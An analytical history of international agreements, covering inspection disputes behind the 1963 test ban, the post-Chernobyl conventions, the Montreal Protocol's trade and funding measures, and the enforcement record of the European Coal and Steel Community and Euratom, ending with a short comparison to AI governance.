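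### Eight years of argument over inspections

The test ban of August 1963 required more of its parties and took much longer to negotiate. Alarm about fallout had started the talks. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was nearly twice as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout sickened people on another atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The Soviet Union proposed an end to testing in May 1955.

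In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that other countries would record any nuclear explosion, so a government that broke a test ban would be exposed to the whole world. Eisenhower replied publicly that a ban could not be "automatically self-enforcing", because only the largest explosions were certain to be detected. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*, which prints the text of the ban with a history of the talks, calls verification the most persistent barrier to agreement.

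Underground tests were difficult to identify because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of at least 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, they expected the network to detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some tremors to find out what caused them. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors.

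After a series of American underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union and so concluded that many more earthquakes than expected would resemble explosions. The United States asked for more inspections, and the Soviet delegation dismissed the new data as a diversion. The analysts' work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

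In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to visit a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would usually accept three, but it withdrew that offer in late 1961. After the missile crisis Khrushchev again offered two or three, apparently believing that an American negotiator had hinted at two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only numbers the negotiator had mentioned were eight to ten. The Americans later came down to seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six.

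If 20 visits would have covered a fifth of the unexplained tremors, there were about a hundred such tremors a year. Inspectors choosing at random would have had a 7% chance of visiting the site of a secret test with seven visits, and a 3% chance with three. Intelligence could have improved those odds, but neither quota came close to certainty. American officials had accepted as early as 1959 that inspections only had to deter cheating, not catch every case.

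The quarrel over inspections was also about spying. Eisenhower had valued them partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A rival that intends to obey a rule can still have good reason to refuse inspection, because inspectors also learn things unrelated to compliance.

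### A ban on what each side could see for itself

The solution was to exclude underground tests from the ban. John McCone, who ran the American Atomic Energy Commission, had suggested this in early 1959. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected that the Soviet government would use the offer as an excuse to leave the talks and blame the United States. Eisenhower made a similar offer that April anyway. The Soviet Union rejected it and another in 1962.

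Khrushchev changed his position in a speech on 2 July 1963. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a treaty ten days later. It banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect a breach from outside the other's territory. Underground explosions remained legal unless they sent radioactive debris across a border. The ban covered peaceful explosions too, since nobody could tell them from weapons tests without further controls.

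As in the five-firm example, a threat to retaliate deters cheating only if the others are likely to notice the cheating. The negotiators in effect limited the ban to the kinds of test that were almost certain to be detected, and so gave up the part of the bargain that would have constrained the arms race most.

The withdrawal clause, which no party has used, suits a treaty without a court because each state judges for itself whether events justify leaving. The required notice gives the others time to prepare their own tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, supported ratification on condition that the country stayed ready to resume testing in the air, so the main penalty for breaking the treaty was in place from the start.

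### What happened underground

Testing increased after the ban. The three original parties carried out 591 tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,199 from 1964 to 1992, when the last of them stopped testing, according to the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. That is an average of about 31 tests a year before the ban and 41 a year after it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* argues that an early ban on all tests could have prevented the development of warheads small enough for one missile to carry several.

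Some underground nuclear tests leaked radioactive material, which could breach the treaty if it crossed a border. The National Security Archive (2013), an American research institute, published the diplomatic records. In January 1965 the United States collected debris from a Soviet test and raised it with the Soviet ambassador, who denied that any had left the country. Moscow also thought the treaty covered only radioactive particles, while Washington thought it covered gases as well. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry released a radioactive cloud, and Canada detected particles from it.

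By then both governments had largely stopped publicising each other's leaks. An American official told a British diplomat in 1971 that this "gentlemen's agreement" benefited both. Each government could detect the other's leaks, but the only real sanction was to abandon the treaty, which would have been far too strong a response. After Baneberry made the front pages, the United States did suspend its tests for six months and worked on containing them better. The Soviet government had less to fear from public opinion, and its tests kept leaking.

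The parties nevertheless kept the main rule. None of the original three has exploded a nuclear weapon in the open air since the treaty took effect on 10 October 1963, and it is still in force. The Arms Control Association's count, last reviewed in October 2025, shows no nuclear test of any kind by any country since North Korea's in September 2017.

### How much the crisis had to do with it

There is good evidence that the crisis mattered. In his letter to Khrushchev as it ended, Kennedy wrote that they should give priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban". Khrushchev replied that December that, with Cuba settled, they could solve the "far simpler question" of testing. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Glenn Seaborg traces the growth of trust between the two leaders to the peaceful end of the crisis. Seaborg had followed the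 talks as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, so he knew the American side well but had less access to Soviet reasoning.

However, the timing suggests that fear alone did not produce the treaty. After the crisis, the parties first sought a ban on all tests, but the talks again failed over inspections. Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the danger had passed. The treaty they signed that summer closely resembled what the United States had offered before the crisis.

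Other motives had grown stronger in the meantime. Kennedy wanted to stop China from building a bomb, or at least to isolate it. He told reporters in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Khrushchev feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and his quarrel with Mao was becoming an open break. Burr and Montford also consider the secret letters between the leaders important, along with Kennedy's June speech at American University, which called for an easing of the Cold War. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

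A confrontation can easily make rivals less willing to trust each other, and earlier crises had set back efforts to ban nuclear tests. In the spring of 1960, negotiators had narrowed their differences to a few points for a summit in Paris, but the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before the leaders met, and they lost the chance to agree. The voluntary pause in testing then ended in 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin.

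Most plausibly, fallout and eight years of talks determined what the treaty contained, while the missile crisis made both leaders more eager to sign something. It is much harder to say whether they would have signed without the crisis, because the limited ban was already on offer and the Chinese motive would still have existed.

### Two conventions in five months

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after the Swedish government pressed it, according to an essay on "warning shots" in The Option Space, an AI governance newsletter. No treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours.

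On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to tell any country that may be affected "forthwith" what has happened, where and when. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency allows a state to ask the others for help through the agency.

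Much of the work was already done. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on information exchange in 1985, and a group of experts turned them into draft treaties in about four weeks in July and August 1986. The agency also had its own lawyers and engineers, and members from both blocs, including the Soviet Union. The Option Space argues that without the agency the conventions would probably have taken years, and points out that states spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. That comparison is weak evidence because the Law of the Sea treaty covered far more ground, as the essay partly concedes. The guidelines are better evidence because they show which parts of the work the drafters could skip.

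The conventions also went through quickly because they required little of governments. The state where an accident happens first judges whether it could matter to another country's safety. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is optional. A state that receives a request for help must "promptly decide" whether it can help, and may decide that it cannot. The parties may take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of this when it joins, and both the United States and the Soviet Union did so. Neither convention requires a state to pay for damage abroad, and no government obtained compensation from Moscow for Chernobyl.

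In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The French nuclear safety institute placed its origin between the Volga and the Urals, and a study by Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019) pointed to the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had taken place there. The levels that reached Europe were too low to harm health, so a government could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone. Neighbouring countries could detect the release, much as Sweden had in 1986, but they could not compel an explanation.

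Both conventions remain in force, and each has more than 120 parties. Governments that report an accident promptly gain some goodwill and early help, which is probably why most are content to belong.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The 1986 conventions deal with the aftermath of an accident, and states took eight years to agree on a treaty about preventing one. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments worried about the old Soviet-designed reactors still running in eastern Europe. The agency's members adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996.

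The convention covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Its preamble commits the parties to "fundamental safety principles" rather than detailed standards. Each party must have a regulator with real powers, separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy, and must review the safety of its existing plants. If a party can't upgrade an unsafe plant, it should plan to shut the plant down "as soon as practically possible", but it may consider its energy needs and the economic cost when setting the date.

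The convention relies on peer review instead of enforcement. Each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, the others send written questions, and they all meet at least once every three years to discuss the answers confidentially. Peer review in the nuclear industry usually involves staff of other operators inspecting a plant, as they do in the association that operators founded after Chernobyl, whereas governments under the convention review one another's reports. Parties that disagree about what the convention requires are to consult each other.

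Confidential review by fellow specialists may well help a regulator who wants to improve and needs arguments to use at home. Chayes and Chayes expected this kind of help to do more good than penalties. But such review gives other states no leverage over a government that finds safety too expensive.

In eastern Europe, Lithuania shut both old reactors at Ignalina, Bulgaria shut four at Kozloduy and Slovakia shut two at Bohunice, at great expense and despite opposition at home. They did so mainly because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership and helped to pay for it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had called for much the same thing, but it included no reward for closing reactors and no penalty for keeping them open.

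After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to oblige parties to bring existing plants closer to the standards for new ones. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed the amendment. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted a declaration with similar aims but no legal force. The convention now has more than 90 parties, including nearly every country with nuclear power stations, but its duties have not changed since 1994.

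### From a hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but the industry fended off wider controls for years. In March 1985 a group of states signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on production. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

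The ozone hole alarmed the public, but its role in the Montreal Protocol is unclear. The Option Space lists clear proof of cause among the conditions for an international agreement after a warning shot. When governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately disregarded the hole for that reason. They relied on older predictions of slow worldwide ozone loss. Firm evidence of what caused the hole came within weeks of the signing and mainly influenced the later, stricter rules.

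The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. It could not take effect until at least 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no government had to restrain its own industry while most of its rivals carried on as before. The Chernobyl notification convention needed only three states to take effect, which makes sense because the duty to notify places little burden on a state even if few others accept it.

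### Trade, money and the power to tighten

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of CFCs from states that had not joined, and later exports to them. They also had to ban imports from those states of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but decided this was not practical. A state outside the protocol could avoid these measures by meeting its limits and reporting data.

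Scott Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties tend to keep few members when cooperation would bring large gains, but in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) he treats Montreal as an important exception and gives much of the credit to its trade measures. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, so countries lost more by staying out as the treaty grew. The threat of trade restrictions was also believable, because carrying it out did not hurt the honest parties as it did in the five-firm example. A country that has restricted its CFC producers has something to gain from keeping out foreign CFCs, which would undercut its own firms and undo the environmental benefit. South Korea, which exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, joined in 1992.

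Trade measures alone would have been harsh on poor countries and might not have worked on the largest. Countries that used very little CFC per person received ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out because they expected to need cheap refrigeration and had done little to cause the problem. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Industrial countries promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

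The provisions on revision were just as unusual. The parties must have experts reassess the science and the available technology at least every four years. They can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, without a fresh ratification. Since the early 1990s, such a decision has required two-thirds of the votes, including majorities among both the developing countries and the rest. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, though a government that objects knows it could be outvoted. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

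The parties soon used these powers, agreeing in 1990 to end the use of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996. The Protocol has cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 98% from its 1990 level, according to The Option Space, and every UN member state has ratified it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have been fairly gentle with members that fall behind. In 1995 Russia told the others that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs around 2000. Under the test ban treaty, members could only ignore a breach or end the treaty.

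### How the producers came to accept limits

The Option Space attributes the change in the industry to DuPont, which had developed profitable alternatives to CFCs and so came to support regulation. This simplifies DuPont's history. The company was the largest producer, making about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it had promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed they endangered health, but it also led the opposition to controls. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1981, when American regulation began to look unlikely.

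In September 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group announced their support for international limits. DuPont had no substitutes ready to sell, but estimated that it could produce them in about five years if regulation created a market, since no customer would pay more for a new chemical while the old one was cheap and legal.

The American producers also had reason to expect a law. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 to make it act on CFCs, and the settlement set a deadline for a decision. Rules in the United States alone would have shifted business to European competitors such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. The spray-can ban had already put American firms at that disadvantage, whereas a treaty would bind their competitors too.

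DuPont still resisted ending CFC production altogether. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making them. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out production completely. The evidence clearly had some effect, but DuPont also had little to lose financially, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it was well placed to sell the replacements. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe conclude in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont backed the rules largely because it expected to gain from them.

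Limits can be profitable even for firms without a substitute. The American government divided the permitted output of ozone-depleting chemicals among existing producers according to what they had made in 1986. Supply fell, prices rose and newcomers could not enter the market. Congress then taxed the chemicals, partly to recover the extra profits. Competition law would normally have forbidden the firms to agree on such quotas themselves, but they could lawfully obey quotas that a government had set.

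From 1988 more than a dozen rival producers also shared the cost of testing whether the new chemicals were toxic, so that each didn't have to repeat the same long studies. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives the treaty's technical panels much of the credit for the later cuts. Engineers from firms that used CFCs sat on these panels and told governments which uses they could already replace. Their assessments were often more encouraging than the industry's earlier warnings.

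A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. CFCs were a small part of their business, and the companies could hope to sell their customers alternatives. Few dangerous industries offer such good conditions for a phase-out. A firm whose whole value depends on the dangerous product would have far more to lose from one.

### Detection, outsiders and revision

Violations of the test ban and the Montreal Protocol are easier to detect because they leave traces in air that anyone can sample. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell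 again. The scientists had found the breach without inspecting any factories, but they were partly lucky in its location, since large areas of the world have no monitoring station close enough to trace a source.

Nobody can judge from abroad whether a reactor's staff are well trained or its regulator is independent. States could have admitted inspectors with real powers, but in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety they chose to rely on their own reports. The other option is to limit a rule to what outsiders can see, as negotiators did in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Such a rule is durable, but it may leave the most dangerous activity unregulated.

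France and China lost nothing by refusing to sign the test ban. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests over the South Pacific from the mid-1960s, and 23 Chinese atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980. The US Defense Department secretly collected data from the French tests, although State Department officials warned in 1972 that this might amount to taking part in them, which the treaty forbids. France and China eventually stopped, but the treaty gave the other states no way to make them stop sooner.

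The treaties also developed differently over time. In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the test ban to underground explosions, and enough others supported them to force a conference in January 1991. The treaty lets each of its three original parties veto amendments. That rule had protected the ban from being weakened, but the United States made clear that it would block any amendment, so the ban could not be extended.

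The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year and have extended it to problems that its negotiators did not foresee. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, the parties agreed to cut these gases too, although they do little harm to ozone. More than 160 parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment. From 2033, they must stop trading in these gases with any state that has not joined the amendment.

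## The European Coal and Steel Community after the Second World War

In 1951, six European states created the European Coal and Steel Community, which taxed mines and steelworks, inspected their books and fined them. No international body could fine a chemical company for exceeding the limits of the Montreal Protocol, signed 36 years later. The Community's treaty ran for fifty years, but member states ignored many of its rules and refused to let the Community act in its first serious crisis.

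### Why coal and steel

In 1950 coal supplied most of western Europe's energy, and steel went into tanks and guns as well as railways and houses. Much of the best coking coal, which steelmakers need for their blast furnaces, came from the Ruhr in West Germany, and French steelworks in Lorraine depended on it. A German government in sole control of the Ruhr could rearm, and in a shortage it could keep the coal for German industry.

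To contain this danger, the occupying Allies capped West German steel output at 11.1 million tonnes a year, and in 1949 they set up an International Ruhr Authority to oversee the region's coal and steel. But by then the United States clearly planned to restore a sovereign Germany, largely free of outside control (Alter and Steinberg, *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, 2007). France was going to lose its hold on the Ruhr, so its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, needed something to replace that control.

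Jean Monnet, who ran France's plan for industrial recovery, gave Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, a proposal. Schlie (2020) writes in *The Schuman plan from today's perspective* that Monnet had thought during the war about merging western Europe's heavy industries, and that the merger was also meant to serve French economic interests. French planners wanted to expand their steel industry, so they needed Ruhr coal on the same terms as German firms. West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, stood to gain an equal seat in a common body in place of foreign supervision.

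### What Schuman promised

On 9 May 1950 Schuman proposed to put all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other European countries could join. He said war between France and Germany would then become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible" (European Union, *Schuman Declaration May 1950*).

Most of the declaration was about recovery. It promised modern plants, an end to customs duties on coal and steel, better living conditions for workers and a fund to help firms restructure. Schuman said the new organisation would expand production, unlike international cartels, which held it back to keep profits high. Independent people would run the High Authority, its decisions would be enforceable in every member country, and a United Nations representative would report on its work twice a year.

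The negotiators scaled back these ambitions. The Dutch feared an authority that answered to nobody and obtained a Council of Ministers to control it. Belgian, Dutch and Italian firms demanded subsidies and time to adjust. The final treaty did not provide for a UN representative and required only that the UN be kept informed.

Britain stayed out because its government would not accept the principle of a High Authority before the talks began. Britain was western Europe's largest coal producer, but the six member states could go ahead without it because they still gained from trade with one another. An agreement to restrain production would have been harder to start without the largest producer.

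### How the treaty reached individual firms

The six governments signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* in Paris on 18 April 1951. The High Authority had nine members, no more than two from any country, who served for six years and decided by majority. They could not take instructions from any government. They also could not hold an interest in a coal or steel business while in office or for three years afterwards.

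Under the Treaty of Paris, a decision of the High Authority bound a firm as soon as the firm received it. Most treaties instead oblige a state to pass a law, which then binds its firms. The table lists the High Authority's main powers.

| Power over firms | Limit on the power | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information and check it | Had to protect trade secrets | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day the breach continued |
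| Tax coal and steel production | 1% of average value, unless two-thirds of the Council agreed to more | A surcharge of 5% for each quarter a payment was late |
| Set production quotas | Only in a "manifest crisis", normally with the Council's consent | The value of the excess output |
| Forbid cartels | Could permit some joint buying, joint selling and specialisation | 10% of annual turnover, for agreements to restrict output, technical development or investment |

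Because of the levy, the High Authority did not have to ask governments for its budget each year. Its inspectors had the same rights in each country as that country's own tax officials. If a firm refused to pay a fine, the national authorities had to collect it, and they could check only that the order was genuine. A government that wanted to protect its steelmakers from a fine would have had to obstruct its own legal system.

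Firms could also appeal against the High Authority's decisions, within a month, to a Court of Justice of seven judges. An appeal did not suspend a decision unless the Court said so. The judges could annul a decision that exceeded the High Authority's powers or broke the treaty, but they generally could not replace its economic judgement with their own.

The penalties for states were weaker, and the High Authority could not fine them. If a government broke the treaty, the High Authority recorded the breach and set a deadline, and the government could appeal to the Court. After that, the High Authority needed the approval of two-thirds of the Council before it could withhold money or let other members retaliate.

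The treaty had a fifty-year term and, unlike the test ban, no withdrawal clause. Every member had to ratify any amendment. A government that came to dislike the treaty could not easily leave or change it, but it could fail to comply, and several did.

### Rules without much obedience

The High Authority required steel firms to publish their prices and charge them to every buyer. In 1954 it admitted that most were not doing so. It then let firms depart from their published prices by up to 2.5%, but French and Italian steelmakers challenged this and the Court struck it down. Alter and Steinberg call the Community mainly a "paper tiger" and remark that the High Authority was the only party truly held to the rules.

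Governments also broke the rules. The French government controlled domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty, and Italy kept exceptions to the rules after its five-year transition had ended. West Germany paid its miners a bonus that lowered their employers' costs, which a Dutch coal association challenged in 1956. The Court ruled the bonus illegal in 1961, but the German government did not repeal it until 1964.

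The treaty lasted its full term, but compliance with some of its main market rules was poor from the start. The Community did remove openly discriminatory taxes and prices, which was easy because steelmakers in the 1950s sold mainly to their home markets.

### The coal glut of 1958–59

Monnet had designed the treaty for a shortage. By the late 1950s Europe had too much coal because oil was plentiful and lower freight costs had made American coal cheap. Pithead stocks rose from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958. Even the efficient Ruhr mines could not sell all they produced, and Belgium's old mines fared worst.

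The High Authority asked the Council to agree that there was a manifest crisis, so that it could limit production and imports. It needed four of the six votes, including that of France or West Germany, the two largest producers. On 14 May 1959 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour, and France, West Germany and Italy voted against (Laybourn, 1959, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, Le Monde). The plan would have passed if either France or West Germany had changed sides, but not if only Italy had, because the four votes would not have included a large producer.

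The French minister who chaired the meeting, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, told reporters that a supranational authority had no business restricting the output of individual firms, although the treaty had given it that power. He also said that most ministers expected the market to recover soon. According to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*, French officials had hinted that they might disobey an order to cut production, which would help Belgian miners by "exporting unemployment into France". CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) reports that West Germany feared a centrally controlled economy. It also claims that all six governments opposed direct intervention, but the vote Laybourn recorded contradicts this.

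Belgium had threatened to close its coal market to the other members if the Council did nothing. The ministers agreed that evening to extra unemployment pay for Belgian miners and subsidies for Belgian coal. The Community survived its first crisis by suspending its common market for Belgium, the member in most difficulty. At the end of the year, the High Authority let Belgium restrict its coal trade with the rest of the Community under a clause for members whose economies faced serious disturbance.

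### Mandatory quotas for steel

The second test began with the world steel slump of 1974. Within a year, steel prices inside the Community fell by 40% and export prices by half. The European Commission, which also ran the wider European Economic Community (EEC), had taken over the High Authority's powers in a 1967 merger.

The Commission first tried voluntary limits. In 1976 the large steelmakers formed an association called Eurofer, and from 1977 firms promised the Commission they would limit deliveries. But some small, efficient mills around Brescia in Italy ignored the restrictions, and some French and German firms gave hidden rebates or delivered more than customers had ordered, supposedly by accident. The Commission also set minimum prices for some products and fined about twenty firms in 1978–79 for breaking the price rules, but a price war still broke out in 1980.

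In October 1980 the Council agreed to declare a manifest crisis, and the Commission imposed quotas that eventually covered about 80% of steel products. Only the West German government opposed compulsory quotas, and it gave way in return for a plan to phase out state aid to steel.

To check compliance with the quotas, the European Commission required firms to keep a standard set of records, including a log of each batch of steel, daily production by shift, and invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas and oxygen. A steelworks cannot make thousands of extra tonnes without using more electricity, so a firm that hid output in one record would have had to falsify several others to match.

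The Commission enforced its production quotas with fines, even against a large firm from the most powerful member state. A government answer in Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, lists 18 firms fined for overproduction between late 1980 and the end of 1981, including eleven Italian and four German firms. The fines came to about 45.6 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro), of which Klöckner, a German company, owed 33.4 million. The usual rate was 75 ECU for each tonne over quota. Klöckner had built a large modern plant and argued that its quota was ruinously low, but it lost its appeal to the Court.

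The effect of the quotas is less clear. Italian steel production rose by 9.1% between 1978 and 1980, under the looser measures, and fell by 6.6% in the first year of mandatory quotas, according to Hansard (1982). But demand was falling too. Alter and Steinberg point out that firms kept breaking the rules because their governments kept rescuing them. A fine has little effect on a company whose government will cover its losses. Alter and Steinberg also cite the economist Kent Jones, who found that cheating on prices stopped only when higher input costs made the official prices profitable.

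The quotas ended on 30 June 1988. Kenneth Clarke, the British minister who announced this, complained that the quotas had prevented efficient British producers from exploiting their advantage (Hansard, 1988). When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, several firms asked for new intervention, but the governments refused.

Alter and Steinberg give several reasons why the governments accepted in 1980 what they had rejected in 1959. They now agreed that demand would not recover and that large plants had to close. They had already spent years and a great deal of money on national rescues that failed. American complaints about cheap European steel affected them all, and they could blame unelected officials in Brussels for the closures. The treaty's expiry date also limited how much power they were giving away, though this reason is less convincing because the treaty had more than twenty years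 left. The Commission already had the legal powers it needed, but the governments let it use them only after six years of losses.

### Why the Community lasted

Ernst Haas gave the most hopeful explanation in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He expected cooperation to spread from one sector to the next, because firms and unions that benefited from common rules would press for more of them and shift some of their loyalty to the new institutions. Kriesberg (1960), in *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan*, similarly suggested that the Community could build support through its influence on people's daily work. The best evidence for Haas is that the same six states founded the EEC in 1957 and copied much of the Community's legal design, including a procedure for national courts to refer questions to the Court of Justice, which became central to European law.

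Haas's account fits the sequence of events better than it fits the motives. Governments rejected a similar community for transport and gave the EEC weaker enforcement powers than the High Authority had. If success in coal and steel had won them over, they should have been willing to grant at least as much power the second time. The steel firms that asked for help in the 1990s had not transferred their loyalty either, since they had always wanted support from whichever government would provide it.

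Alan Milward, an economic historian, argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984) and *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992) that governments pooled powers when this helped them carry out national plans. French planners needed German coal for their steel programme. A charge on German and Dutch coal financed payments to Belgium's mines, which gave the Belgian government time to avoid mass closures. Milward's account also explains why members ignored rules that threatened jobs at home. It explains less well why France stayed after cheap American coal had made access to the Ruhr less important.

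In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Andrew Moravcsik explained integration as a series of bargains between governments pursuing mainly economic interests. He argued that governments give powers to a common body to make their promises to one another believable. His book concentrates on the EEC and its successors, but the argument also fits the steel quotas, which West Germany accepted in exchange for limits on subsidies. The 1959 vote also supports it, because the High Authority could do nothing once the two largest producers objected. But an economic bargain does not explain why the six chose coal and steel, because fear of Germany mattered so much in that choice.

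John Gillingham put more weight on American pressure in *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe* (1991). American officials helped draft the treaty's rules against cartels, and John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, pressed the Ruhr companies to accept the break-up of their coal and steel holdings. In a doctoral thesis based on archives in five countries, Leucht (2008) also traced the treaty to networks of Americans and Europeans who worked on it together. Gillingham also stressed that producers kept their old habits of collusion. Steelmakers from the Community formed a new export cartel in 1953, and by 1958 the effort to break up German industry was over. But he credited the plan with ending the contest to dominate Europe's heavy industry, which had wrecked earlier attempts at a settlement.

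American pressure and French economic need together explain why the treaty was signed better than why it lasted, because both had weakened by 1960. Bargaining between governments best explains when they used the treaty's powers. The treaty lasted partly because members could ignore the rules they disliked, and partly because leaving after 1967 would have meant a quarrel with the institutions that also ran the EEC. In 1991 the Commission announced that it would let the treaty expire on schedule, and the governments gladly agreed.

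### A common army and a common nuclear inspectorate

The same six states also tried to pool their armies, as they had pooled coal and steel. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Europe. The French government did not want a German army, so it proposed a European one. In May 1952 the six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have a common budget and a nine-member executive modelled on the High Authority.

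West Germany and the Benelux countries ratified the European Defence Community treaty. In France successive governments delayed the vote for two years, during which Stalin died and the Korean War ended. Dulles, the American secretary of state, threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of his country's commitment to Europe if the treaty failed. Despite this threat, the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 on 30 August 1954 to drop the treaty without debating its substance.

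American backing was not enough to bring the defence treaty into force, even though it had the same members as the coal and steel treaty and a similar design. Gaullists and Communists in the Assembly could agree that a state without its own army was hardly a state, but few voters thought statehood depended on steel pricing. Timing also mattered. The coal and steel treaty took 15 months from signature to entry into force, while the defence treaty was still not in force after 27, by which time the fear that had prompted it had eased. West Germany instead joined NATO in 1955, with a promise not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its soil.

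The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, went further in binding firms. Its 1957 treaty requires anyone who runs a civil nuclear plant to describe it to the Commission and keep accounts of all nuclear material. Inspectors may go anywhere and question anyone that their task requires. If an operator refuses an inspection, the Commission can obtain an order from the president of the Court of Justice, or issue its own in an emergency. An operator that breaks the rules may receive a warning, lose financial or technical help, be placed under outside administrators for up to four months, or lose its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put ANF, a German fuel manufacturer, under administrators for four months after it mistakenly shipped uranium to the United States.

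Euratom's inspectors check whether operators use nuclear material as declared, but the treaty exempts material for defence. France could therefore accept the inspections and still test its first atomic bomb in 1960. Euratom's founders left out weapons much as the test ban's negotiators later left out underground tests. The inspections have continued within those limits since the late 1950s. Members also had a practical reason to accept them, since the United States would supply nuclear fuel only if assured that nobody would divert it to weapons.

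### How far the precedent reaches

*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (Djeffal, 2018) presents the Community as a model for governing AI. Djeffal argues that AI resembles steel because people can turn it into either weapons or useful tools, and that data feeds AI as coal feeds steelmaking. The comparison between the materials is reasonable, but the political conditions of 1950 are harder to match. The AI declaration that Djeffal praised, which 25 European states signed in April 2018, was an informal agreement with no authority to enforce it.

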